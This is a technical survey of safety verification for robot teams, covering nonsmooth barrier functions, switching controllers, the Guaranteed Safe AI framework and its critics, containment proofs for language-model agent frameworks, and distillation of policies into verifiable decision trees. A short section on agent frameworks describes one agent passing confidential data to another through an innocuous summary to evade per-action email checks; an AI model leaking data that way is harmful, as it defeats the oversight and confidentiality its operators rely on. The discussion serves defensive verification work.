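The gap between two robots is an unusually convenient safety score. Other scores have kinks or jumps, and some requirements have no natural score. Kinks are the easiest of these to handle.

### Kinks in the team score

The team score has kinks where two pairs tie for closest, but these don't change its Lipschitz bound, so the covering argument still works. *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (2016) relies on a more general version of this fact, that the minimum or maximum of smooth functions is piecewise smooth and locally Lipschitz. The flow condition for barrier functions is harder to apply because it uses the slope of the score, which has more than one value at a tie.

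*Nonsmooth Barrier Functions with Applications to Multi-Robot Systems* (Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt, 2017) extends barrier functions to scores with kinks. It replaces the gradient with the generalised gradient, a set containing every limit of the gradients at nearby states and every weighted average of those limits. For |x| at zero, this set contains every number from −1 to 1. The flow condition must hold for every element of the set. If the score is a minimum of smooth functions, checking the gradient of each function that attains the minimum is enough.

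A policy whose commands jump adds a second difficulty. If it pushes the state left on one side of a surface and right on the other, the state can slide along the surface at an average of the two velocities, which neither command would produce alone. A follow-up paper, *Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems*, requires each command to satisfy the flow condition for every function whose value is within a small tolerance of the minimum. All the commands near a tie then satisfy the condition for all the tied functions, and so does any average of those commands.

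The diamond-shaped region from the section on barrier functions shows why the tolerance matters. Two functions meet at its top corner, and a controller that enforces only the lower one can always find a command, yet the state slides out of the region. With the tolerance, the command has to satisfy both functions. Their requirements are opposite, so no command can meet both, and the check correctly fails.

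### The soft minimum

Some methods need a single function without kinks. For m pairs of robots, a designer can use the soft minimum

h_soft(x) = −(1/k)·ln Σ exp(−k·h_ij(x)),

where k sets how closely it follows the true minimum h. The largest term in the sum is exp(−k·h), so the sum lies between that term and m times that term. Taking logarithms gives

h − ln(m)/k ≤ h_soft ≤ h.

The soft minimum is never larger than the true one, so h_soft ≥ 0 still means that no robots overlap, but the robots lose some usable space. With k = 100 per metre, the loss is at most 0.04 metres for ten robots (45 pairs) and 0.13 metres for 1,000 robots (499,500 pairs). The second figure is pessimistic because all the pairs would need to have the same gap to reach it. On a flat floor, at most six equal discs can be at the smallest distance from any one disc, so only about 3,000 pairs can share the smallest gap and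 the loss is at most about 0.08 metres.

A larger k reduces the loss but makes the slope change faster. As a robot crosses the midpoint between two walls, the slope of the soft minimum with k = 100 goes from nearly 1 to nearly −1 within about four centimetres, so a verifier that bounds the slope over cells needs very small cells there. In *A Nonsmooth Approach to Controller Synthesis for Boolean Specifications*, Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt (2020) prefer to keep the kinks because smooth substitutes are much harder to differentiate.

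Smoothing out a kink in a barrier function doesn't make the function valid. The braking function works for each pair of robots but fails for a robot caught between two others. A soft minimum over the pairs is smooth, but it fails in the same case.

Ahmad and Leahy (2026) prove in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* that a robot can run several controllers in succession without violating any of its constraints if all the controllers enforce the same soft minimum. Their theorem assumes that the soft minimum, less a small margin, is a valid control barrier function. They checked this assumption only by monitoring whether a suitable command existed during 3,000 simulated runs with a wheeled robot.

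The robot stayed safe in all 3,000 runs with the soft minimum. When each controller enforced only one of the constraints, fewer than 10% of runs with six controllers were safe. Enforcing all the constraints separately at every moment kept the robot safe in 58% of runs in the hardest setting. In that setting, the constraints sometimes ruled out every command, so the robot used its unfiltered command. A different fallback, such as braking, might have brought the result closer to that of the soft minimum.

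### Passing left or right

A requirement that contains "or" is scored by taking a maximum. In the follow-up experiment by Glotfelter and colleagues, two robots led and three followed. Each follower had to stay close to at least one leader, and all five robots had to avoid each other and two obstacles. A follower's connection score is the larger of its scores for the two leaders, and the team score is the smallest of all the connection and collision scores. The team score stayed positive throughout the run. The theorem in that paper doesn't cover requirements that mix "and" and "or" this way, but the 2020 paper gives a method for general combinations.

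The maximum creates a problem at the seam, where two options are equally good. Suppose a robot that can set its velocity directly wants to drive right, and a diamond-shaped obstacle with its left corner at (−3, 0) is in the way. One barrier function for each way round is

B_up = −x + y − 3 and B_down = −x − y − 3.

Straight in front of the corner, both have the same value B. The nonsmooth theory then requires the velocity (v_x, v_y) to satisfy both flow conditions,

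v_x − v_y ≤ κB and v_x + v_y ≤ κB.

The permitted velocity closest to "straight right" is straight right at speed κB, so the robot slows down as it nears the corner and never gets past it. With the B_up constraint alone, it could slide diagonally along the upper side, but at the seam it must satisfy the constraints for both sides, even though the safety condition requires only one.

Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, observed a robot getting stuck in this way. Their controller enforces one barrier function at a time and switches between them. Unrestricted switching cannot guarantee safety, because a robot that alternates fast enough between "up" and "down" moves straight ahead. The usual proof also goes from one switch to the next, so it covers a whole run only if the number of switches is finite.

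Jiang and Clark therefore use two thresholds, η_low and η_high. In the simpler of their two rules, the controller switches only when the current barrier function has fallen to η_low and another is at least η_high. If the barrier functions have Lipschitz constant L and the state moves at a speed of at most D, the time between switches is at least

(η_high − η_low)/(D·L).

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, L = 1.4 and D = 1, that is 0.14 seconds. This rule requires every barrier function to be valid on its own.

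The more flexible rule switches between barrier functions according to the largest margin by which any command can satisfy each function's flow condition. The controller leaves a function when this margin is η_low or less, and moves to one whose margin is at least η_high. This can work with functions that are not valid on their own. For example, a vehicle with a constant forward speed can't stay inside a circle forever, but it can move from the circle into an overlapping half-plane.

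The published theorem for the flexible rule has a gap. It ensures that every state has some barrier function with a margin of ε, where ε is at most η_low, but switching to another barrier function requires a margin of η_high. A vehicle could therefore run out of safe commands under its current barrier function when no other has enough margin for a switch. Requiring a margin of η_high at every state would fix this.

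To verify either rule, Jiang and Clark prove that the set of bad states is empty. Suppose bad states are those where some polynomials ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on are all non-negative. The verifier looks for multipliers s_1, s_2 and so on, each a sum of squares, such that

−1 − s_1·ψ_1 − s_2·ψ_2 − …

is also a sum of squares. At a bad state this expression would be −1 or less, and a sum of squares can't be negative, so no bad state exists.

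| Test, with two state variables | Flexible rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four half-planes around an obstacle | 49 s | 0.16 s |
| Three circles with little overlap | 76 s | 1.1 s |
| Three circles with heavy overlap | 463 s | 1.1 s |

For the obstacle, a single fourth-degree polynomial took 197 seconds to verify and covered less of the safe area. The flexible rule is slow because the verifier must check every combination of overlapping regions. Large teams would be a problem for both rules. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and if each pair can pass on either side, there are 2^45 combinations, or about 35 trillion.

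The method requires polynomial dynamics and commands that directly affect how fast each barrier function changes. The examples involve one vehicle and no learned policy, so engineers would have to use the switching controller as a runtime filter around the trained networks. In a team, the robots would also have to switch together. If one robot has switched to "everyone keeps left" while another still follows "everyone keeps right", neither barrier function protects them.

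### Contact and communication

In large teams, the barrier function can jump when a neighbour comes into range. In other cases, the safety requirement itself jumps. Jimenez Cortes, Thitsa and Coogan cite conditions that work even for discontinuous barrier functions, but to use them a verifier would have to compute the proximal subdifferential, another generalisation of the slope. Replacing the requirement with a graded score is often easier.

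Suppose two robots carry a box and must keep touching it. The distance between gripper and box is zero during contact, so it provides no margin. Contact force does provide one, but in a model with perfectly rigid objects it jumps when contact begins. If the designer models the surface as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the force becomes Lipschitz continuous. A margin of 5 newtons then covers position errors of up to half a millimetre. The proof now depends on the stiffness, and a harder surface would reduce the tolerance.

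Contact can also make the motion change abruptly. Ahmad and Leahy allow the equations of motion to change suddenly, for example where a robot steps from flat ground onto stones. They do this by including every weighted average of the velocities on the two sides of the change. This covers a sudden change in velocity when the controller commands velocity directly. If velocity is part of the state, as it is for robots controlled by acceleration, an impact changes the state instantly. The verifier must then also check that no impact can make the barrier function negative.

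Communication links raise a similar problem. A team is connected if messages can travel between any two of its robots. If robots can talk only within a distance R, the team may become disconnected when one robot moves a millimetre. A designer can give each link a weight that fades to zero at R and arrange the weights in a matrix called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one robot's links, and each other entry is minus the weight of the link between two robots. The second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, the algebraic connectivity, is positive exactly when the team is connected. If three robots stand in a line and both links have weight 1, the algebraic connectivity is 1. It falls to 0.15 if the weight of one link fades to 0.1.

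*Nonsmooth Control Barrier Function Design of Continuous Constraints for Network Connectivity Maintenance* (2021) uses algebraic connectivity, an eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, as a barrier function and explicitly handles the points where it is not differentiable. These points occur where two eigenvalues are equal, as when three robots form an equilateral triangle. Algebraic connectivity is still Lipschitz continuous in the edge weights.

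The graded score rejects some connected teams. If we require algebraic connectivity of at least 0.1, a chain of five robots with full-strength links passes at 0.38, but a chain of ten with equally strong links fails at 0.098. The threshold therefore has to depend on the size of the team. Algebraic connectivity also depends on every robot's position, so it doesn't fit the local checks that make proofs for large teams manageable. Finally, a weight based only on distance ignores walls, which can block a radio signal well inside R.

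### Deadlines and deadlock

A requirement about time applies to a whole run. Manganaris and colleagues describe the robustness score of signal temporal logic, which is the margin for a whole formula. It takes a minimum over time for "always" and a maximum for "eventually". If g(t) is the gap between the robots at time t, the score for "the robots never overlap" is the smallest g(t) in the run. Taking minimums and maximums keeps the score Lipschitz continuous in the trajectory, but its Lipschitz constant as a function of the starting state can grow exponentially with the length of the run, as described in the section on smoothness.

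The size of the score can also be misleading. If a requirement combines a gap in metres with a battery charge in per cent, changing metres to centimetres can change which of the two determines the score, although the score's sign stays the same.

A barrier function needs a condition on the current state, so a designer has to convert a deadline into a schedule. Suppose a robot 20 metres from its charger must reach it within 60 seconds. If d is the remaining distance, the barrier function

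B(x, t) = 20 − t/3 − d

makes the robot complete at least a third of a metre per second on average from the start. The original requirement would also let it wait 30 seconds for another robot to pass and then drive at 0.7 metres per second. The schedule rules this out.

Deadlock is harder because a robot waiting its turn can look exactly like one that will wait forever. One replacement for "no deadlock" is "every robot gets half a metre closer to its goal at least once every ten seconds". The state must then also include each robot's distance from the goal when it last made that much progress, and the time since. The timer jumps back to zero after each half metre, but this jump is harmless because it raises the score. The rule rejects a robot that backs away for 15 seconds to let another through a doorway, even though backing away may prevent a deadlock.

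### "The agents do not mislead the user"

With teams of language-model agents, a more basic difficulty is finding a distance under which nearby states have similar scores, which a covering argument needs. Suppose one agent reads a customer's account, another drafts a reply and a third sends it, and the team must not mislead the customer. There is no agreed distance for this requirement. "Your refund will arrive on Friday" and "Your refund will not arrive on Friday" are almost the same text, but at most one is true. The same reply may also mislead one customer and not another.

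A designer could train a classifier to score replies for honesty and bound its Lipschitz constant. A proof would then show that the classifier accepts every reply in some set, but the classifier might misjudge which replies are misleading.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for such problems. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the disc robots, the world model is the equations of motion with their disturbances, and the specification is h(x) ≥ 0. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound bound on the probability of failure. The definition also allows weaker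 assurances, such as an estimate that converges to a correct bound with more computation.

The proposal ranks the options for each component. Specifications range from none (level 0) to a complete account of everything people might want in every context (level 7). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. At level 4, a logical formula can use a neural network to represent a human concept. The honesty classifier would fit at this level.

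Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a rule against lying has similar problems. A rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. They also warn that, under Goodhart's law, a proxy that usually matches what people mean can stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They respond that AI systems could help to write and criticise specifications, and that most other approaches to AI safety also require formalising the desired behaviour.

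A world model can represent people as a set of possible behaviours, and the specification must then hold for every one. This works well for a human driver whose acceleration has known limits. To verify that replies don't mislead a customer, the set would have to describe what the customer might believe. No reply passes if the set includes every possible misunderstanding, and the guarantee doesn't cover any that are left out.

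### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the world. He concludes that we should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong.

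*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive recorded critiques. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint about world models in the proposal, replying that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula is useful, but it shows how accurate the model must be. With an error probability of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an error probability of about one in a million. Applying the formula also requires justifying the value of ε.

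They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well, and that sufficiently accurate models must therefore be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, while a planner only needs to predict the consequences of the plan it does choose, and can pick one that is easy to predict.

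Their third, stronger reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can check them during operation. Hatfield-Dodds could accept this and still doubt that the proof adds much beyond the list of assumptions. How much it adds depends on the requirement. If the requirement is that a system not mislead customers, nearly all the difficulty lies in writing the specification and modelling the customer. For a rule about which files a program may delete, the specification and model are fairly easy to write, and the hard part is checking every possible sequence of operations. The proposal recommends starting with narrow tasks of this kind, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

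### Verifying the software around the agents

*Containment Verification* (2026) applies formal proof to a narrower kind of rule for language-model agents. It leaves the language model out of the proof and verifies the framework, the ordinary software that passes the model's chosen actions to the outside world. The framework is PocketFlow, a small open design in which a graph describes the steps of an agent's work.

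The proof treats the language model as a procedure that may return any value of the right type. The verifier has to show that the framework enforces the rule for all of these values. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions, and it still holds if engineers replace the model with a more capable one. ReBAR makes a similar assumption when it checks a pair of robots and lets a third robot be anywhere in the region.

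The proof compares an abstract state machine, which describes the permitted behaviour at the boundary, with a concrete one, which describes what the framework does. The verifier shows that the abstract machine permits every step of the concrete one. By induction, every run stays within the rule, much as a barrier condition on one step covers a whole trajectory.

This proof doesn't need a measure of distance between outputs. Suppose agents may send email only to addresses inside the company. The framework compares the part of the address after the @ sign with the company's domain and blocks the message if they differ. The domains either match or differ, so two cases cover every possible message. A proof about robots uses smoothness to extend one check to many states, while this proof uses the structure of the program.

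Such a rule can refer only to things the framework can test exactly, so a misleading email to a colleague passes the check. Rules for single actions can also miss what a team does together. If one agent is allowed to read confidential files and another to email customers, the first could pass a secret to the second in a harmless-looking summary. To prevent this, the framework could mark everything an agent writes after reading a confidential file as confidential, and block any email from an agent that has read marked text. That rule is exact enough to verify, but it would also block many harmless emails.

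## Can a simpler copy of the policy be verified instead?

A proof about the software around an agent doesn't cover the agent's network. If the requirement concerns the policy, as collision avoidance does, engineers can train a simpler model to copy the network, a process called distillation, and then verify the copy. The copy is often a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf that specifies an action. Fidelity is the share of sampled states in which the tree and the network give the same action.

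In a paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, Farooq and Iqbal present what they describe as the first complete pipeline of this kind for teams that communicate. In their main test, five drones must capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each run lasts up to 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays in place or moves one cell, and it exchanges messages with drones up to eight cells away.

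### From networks to trees

A drone's raw observation has 14 numbers. Trees trained on these numbers agreed with the networks in only 78.2% of cases, probably because a tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, while the networks respond to combinations of numbers, such as distances. Farooq and Iqbal therefore calculate 50 features from the state. Adding 15 spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Adding 20 features of the messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding 15 features of the task, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%.

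One decision tree per drone was fitted to 100,000 recorded decisions. The fitting algorithm, CART, picks the comparison that best separates the recorded actions, then repeats this in each branch. The trees are 15 levels deep and contain about 1,800 comparisons each. A whole tree is too large for a person to take in at once, but every path through it is a short list of comparisons that a model checker can process.

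The method works best with discrete messages. In the main design, each drone's network rounds its message to one of 128 learned codes. Two other designs, TarMAC and CommNet, send lists of continuous numbers, which Farooq and Iqbal had to sort into 128 clusters before PRISM could represent them. Fidelity fell to 86.3% and 84.7%, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. The method needs a finite number of states, unlike a covering argument, which needs quantities that change gradually.

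### What PRISM calculates

The pipeline translates each tree into the modelling language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Every comparison uses whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5 cells" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The grid's rules are deterministic, and the model's randomness comes from the starting positions, the estimated behaviour of neighbouring drones and an allowance for the tree's mistakes. If the network chose a leaf's action in 94% of the held-out samples that reached that leaf, the model takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks one of the other four at random.

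PRISM works on the resulting Markov chain. Let p_k(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is already a collision. Otherwise, p_0(s) = 0 and

p_(k+1)(s) = Σ P(s, s′)·p_k(s′), summing over all possible next states s′,

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Suppose a pair of drones is either far apart or near each other. From "far", they move to "near" with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stay far apart. From "near", they collide with probability 0.01 and otherwise move apart. Starting from "far", the collision probability is zero after one step, 0.1% after two and 0.19% after three. After 200 steps it is about 17%. These figures involve no sampling error, but they are only as accurate as the probabilities in the chain.

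The allowance for mistakes could make those probabilities wrong, because a tree and a network disagree in particular states, not at random. Suppose a leaf applies just before two drones meet, and the network disagrees with the leaf's action in 6% of cases, always by moving into the other drone's cell. The chain gives that move a probability of only 1.5%, because it divides the 6% equally among four actions.

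Farooq and Iqbal check 18 requirements, written in a logic that attaches probabilities to statements such as "a collision eventually happens". The five-drone team meets 16 of them, including all five safety requirements.

| Safety requirement | Threshold | PRISM's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| Leaving the grid | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| Minimum distance kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% |
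| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| Team stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% |

The two failures concern capturing all the targets within 200 steps (43.8%, against a threshold of 50%) and dividing up roles (68.8%, against 75%).

The count of 16 includes the requirement that every episode eventually ends, which is true by construction because episodes stop after 200 steps. It also includes the requirement that the team captures at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. There are only three targets, and the paper evaluates both capture requirements over 200 steps, so as written this is the same event as in the failed "all targets" requirement, which had a probability of 43.8%. The two results contradict each other, so either one is wrong or the PRISM formulas differ from the published ones.

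The description of the starting positions also seems incomplete. If each drone started in a cell chosen uniformly and independently, at least two of the five would share a cell in about 2.5% of episodes, which is eight times the reported collision probability of 0.3%. Even if no two drones could share a cell, about one start in six would put a pair in adjacent cells, counting diagonals. That is closer than the paper's example minimum distance of two cells, yet the reported probability of keeping the minimum distance throughout is 97.2%. The starts must follow some additional rule, which readers need to know before using the 0.3% figure.

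### Adding up the pairs

A grid of 400 cells allows 400^5, or about 10^13, arrangements of five drones, before counting velocities and messages. Farooq and Iqbal avoid this by modelling two drones at a time. They then use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one event is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summing over all pairs.

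Adding the collision probabilities for every pair of drones gives an upper bound on the probability of any collision in the team. Five drones form ten pairs, and seven form 21. The bound holds even when collisions between different pairs are related, and it's close when two collisions rarely happen in the same run. For three drones, the sum was 0.12%, while a direct calculation for the whole team gave 0.10%. For seven, the sum was 0.41%, and simulations of the networks gave 0.38%.

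The sum has one term per pair of drones, so it grows faster than the team. At 0.03% per pair, the bound for ten drones would be 45 × 0.03% = 1.35%. The paper describes this bound as approaching the 1% threshold, but it is above it.

The union bound is sound only if the probability for each pair is correct, and each pair's behaviour depends on the drones around it. Farooq and Iqbal represent those drones by averages from 1,000 simulated runs. They sort each drone's situation into one of 48 contexts by its region of the grid, its number of neighbours and their distance. Four of the contexts never occurred in the runs, and half of the others had 87 samples or fewer. An average neighbour gives a more realistic estimate than the worst-case third agent in ReBAR, but averaging can leave out the one arrangement that makes two drones collide.

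To estimate the effect of errors in these averages, Farooq and Iqbal halved the number of runs, which changed the collision result by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this change as the largest possible error for one pair of drones. For seven drones, they calculate an accumulated error of at most 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points and conclude that the total remains well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to the 0.41% gives 2.09%. The same calculation for five drones gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%. If the 0.08 points already refer to the whole team, they don't need to be multiplied, and the totals stay below 0.5%. In either case, the change seen when the number of runs is halved is not an upper limit on the error.

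The reported size of the models also looks too small. Each pair model is said to have about 160,000 reachable states, which is 400 × 400, the number of ways to place two drones on the grid. But the model includes a clock, velocities, messages and recent actions as well, so it should have many more states. The starting positions alone could account for almost all of the 160,000.

Verification took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Farooq and Iqbal say that teams of more than seven or eight would need a different decomposition, such as checking groups of nearby drones together.

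### Do the networks behave like the trees?

To find out, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six requirements.

| Requirement | Trees, from PRISM | Networks, simulated | Difference, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum distance kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
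| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

All six safety differences are larger than the 95% intervals listed beside them, although the paper says they lie within those intervals. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain them. The differences are still small, and in every row the trees do worse than the networks, which is the preferable direction for an error. But the method doesn't ensure that the next team's error will go the same way. The comparison also leaves out two of the five safety requirements, deadlock and connectivity.

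Farooq and Iqbal say that they verify a probabilistic abstraction, not the neural policies directly. They list the copying, the allowance for mistakes and the model of the neighbours as sources of approximation. None of these is certain to overstate the danger, so they don't claim a conservative bound. They describe the result as empirically validated because they rely on simulation to justify applying it to the networks.

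That simulation provides stronger evidence about the networks than the proof does. A rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions. If the episodes are independent, this gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the collision probability, well below the 1% threshold, without using a tree, a model checker or a union bound. The abstraction is more useful for questions that are hard to answer by simulation. For example, PRISM can calculate the collision probability from each starting state, so engineers can look for a rare start that is very dangerous. They would then have to replay that start on the networks.

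### Why fidelity is a weak basis for a guarantee

Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of decisions and an episode lasts H steps, then

p_network ≤ p_tree + H·ε.

If both policies start from the same state, their runs are identical until they first choose different actions, which happens within H steps with probability at most H·ε. For the trained team, H·ε = 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. If the copy's collision probability is 0.3%, guaranteeing at most 1% for the trained team would require H·ε to be at most 0.7%, or a disagreement of at most 0.0035% per step.

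Even this assumes that ε counts a disagreement by any drone. The reported 2.1% is a rate per decision, and the team's run can change as soon as one tree differs from its network. With five drones, the chance of at least one disagreement can be as high as 10.5% per step, and the extra term becomes 5 × 4.2 = 21, which is the average number of disagreements in a full-length episode. To keep the bound below 1%, each drone could disagree in at most 0.0007% of decisions, or one in about 143,000. Confirming this by sampling would take more than 400,000 decisions without a single disagreement, whereas the validation set contains about 420 disagreements in 20,000 decisions. The bound also starts from the trees' true collision probability, so it doesn't cover errors in PRISM's model of the neighbours.

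Fidelity alone cannot give a better bound. Suppose two disc robots meet once in every 200-step run, and whether they collide depends on one decision by robot 1. At that decision, robot 1's tree steers it away from robot 2, but its network steers it into robot 2. The tree and network agree at every other step. The robots then collide in every run under the networks and in none under the trees, even though fidelity is 99.5% for robot 1 and 100% for robot 2.

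Farooq and Iqbal's trees transfer much better than this because most of the disagreements are harmless. Only 7% of them occur when another drone is within two cells. The bound still has to include the rest, because a disagreement far from other drones can send a drone along a different route, where it later meets another drone. Even counting only the nearby disagreements would leave an extra term of 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or about 0.29, for a single drone.

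*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) had already shown that the copy that disagrees less often with the original policy can be the worse policy. In its example, an agent moves along a row of cells, and the best policy goes left and takes an exit just before the end. A copy that always goes left differs from the best policy only at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always goes right differs almost everywhere but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

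Their method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose more reward. The weight is the expected total reward from following the original policy, minus the expected total from taking the worst available action first and then following that policy. VIPER also repeatedly runs the current tree, records the action the network would take in each state the tree reaches, and adds these examples to the training data. For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score. A similar method that weighted all mistakes equally needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

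CART, as Farooq and Iqbal use it, treats all mistakes equally. VIPER's weights might not help much with safety here, because Farooq and Iqbal's training reward subtracts only 1 for a collision and adds 100 for capturing every target. A designer would need weights based on how dangerous a state is instead of how it affects the reward.

### What smoothness could add

If actions are continuous, a designer can measure how far apart the two policies' commands are, as well as how often they differ. Suppose that the commands of the network π and the tree τ differ by at most δ at every state. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop with the network, and let L_u limit how much the next state changes per unit change in the command. Start both from the same state, and let e_H be the distance between the two trajectories after H steps. The tree's command adds a new difference of at most L_u·δ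 at every step, and these differences accumulate as described in the section on smoothness, which gives

e_H ≤ L_u·δ·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), for L different from 1.

The tree's commands may jump from one leaf to the next, because the argument uses only the network's Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the disc robots set their velocities ten times a second, so that L_u = 0.1, and let L = 1.02 and δ = 0.05 metres per second. After 20 steps, no robot is more than 0.12 metres from its position in the tree's run. The gap between two robots can differ from the gap in the tree's run by at most twice that, so if a proof shows that the trees keep all gaps at 0.24 metres or more, the networks can't cause a collision in those two seconds from any starting state the proof covers. After 200 steps, the position bound is about 13 metres and the required gap is 26 metres, which is too large to be useful on most floors.

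A barrier function avoids the growth. Suppose B has Lipschitz constant L_B, and a proof shows that the trees satisfy the flow condition with some margin:

B(F_τ(x)) ≥ λB(x) + L_B·L_u·δ wherever B(x) ≥ 0,

where F_τ is the closed loop with the trees. From the same state, the networks' next state lies within L_u·δ of the trees', so the value of B there is lower by at most L_B·L_u·δ. The networks therefore satisfy the ordinary flow condition, and B proves them safe for any number of steps. With L_B = 2, the extra margin is only 0.01.

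Average fidelity can't supply δ, because it measures only how often the actions match in sampled states, while δ must bound the largest difference in any state. In Farooq and Iqbal's grid, δ would be zero if a drone and its tree made the same move in every state, and at least a whole cell if they differed in even one.

For continuous commands, a verifier could obtain δ by bounding the network's output over each leaf's region. Each check covers a single decision, so the analysis over time would involve only the tree.

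The number of leaves is the main obstacle. Suppose each robot's command changes by at most 0.2 metres per second for each metre the robots move. For a leaf's fixed command to stay within 0.05 metres per second of the network's, the leaf may need to be small enough to keep every robot within 0.25 metres of its position at the leaf's centre. Covering a 10-by-10-metre floor takes at least 800 squares of that size per robot, which means 640,000 leaves for two robots and more than 10^14 for five. Leaves can be larger if they contain a linear formula instead of a fixed command, as in one of VIPER's trees.

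### Using the tree as the policy

Bastani and colleagues avoid the transfer problem by using the tree as the controller. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that, like the network, played perfectly in 50 test runs. The solver Z3 still found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball gets past it. They found two repairs, either adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

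The original network handled that case correctly, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. Neither a counterexample nor a safety proof for the tree necessarily applies to the network.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend the method to teams in *MAVIPER*, and they too intend to deploy the trees. Their simpler version trains each tree while the other agents still follow their networks, so a tree never learns to work with its partners' trees. MAVIPER instead grows all the trees together, one level at a time. It predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and discards training examples in which too few of those trees would choose correctly. The trees have at most six levels so that people can read them. Milani and colleagues test the trees in 100 episodes and do not verify them formally, but engineers could give such trees to a model checker.

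*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) simplifies the environment as well as the policy. The method learns a small discrete model of an unknown environment and a distilled policy for that model, then bounds the difference in behaviour between the model and the environment, with a stated error and confidence. A follow-up, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), explains how to run the distilled policy in the original environment by translating each state into the model and each chosen action back.

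In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2022) verifies a simplified model of the team's task before training the agents, then uses the result to restrict what they may do during and after training. The guarantee depends on the simplified model, and the thesis includes a method for reusing earlier learning when that model is found to be inaccurate.

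### Querying the original network

A model checker can check some policies without a simpler copy. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) builds the Markov chain by running the trained network at every state it can reach. The tool starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats. The network can have any architecture, because the tool uses only its outputs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) explains that checking a full model, with every action left open, becomes intractable for larger environments, and presents the tool's architecture as a remedy.

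The number of states still limits this method. In one test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles. On an 11-by-11 grid, the chain had 1,771,561 states (121³), one for each way to place the agent and the two obstacles. Building it took 65 minutes and checking it took another five. On a 12-by-12 grid, with almost three million states, the check failed.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to agents that take turns, so Farooq and Iqbal's description of such tools as limited to single agents needs qualifying. The state includes whose turn it is, and the tool queries that agent's network. For three agents collecting coins on a 4-by-4 grid, the tool took 47 seconds to compute a collision probability of 36%. It also handled 100 agents in a very simple game whose chain had only 100 states. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the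 tool replaces it with one that always takes the most likely action, so the result may not apply to the policy as deployed.

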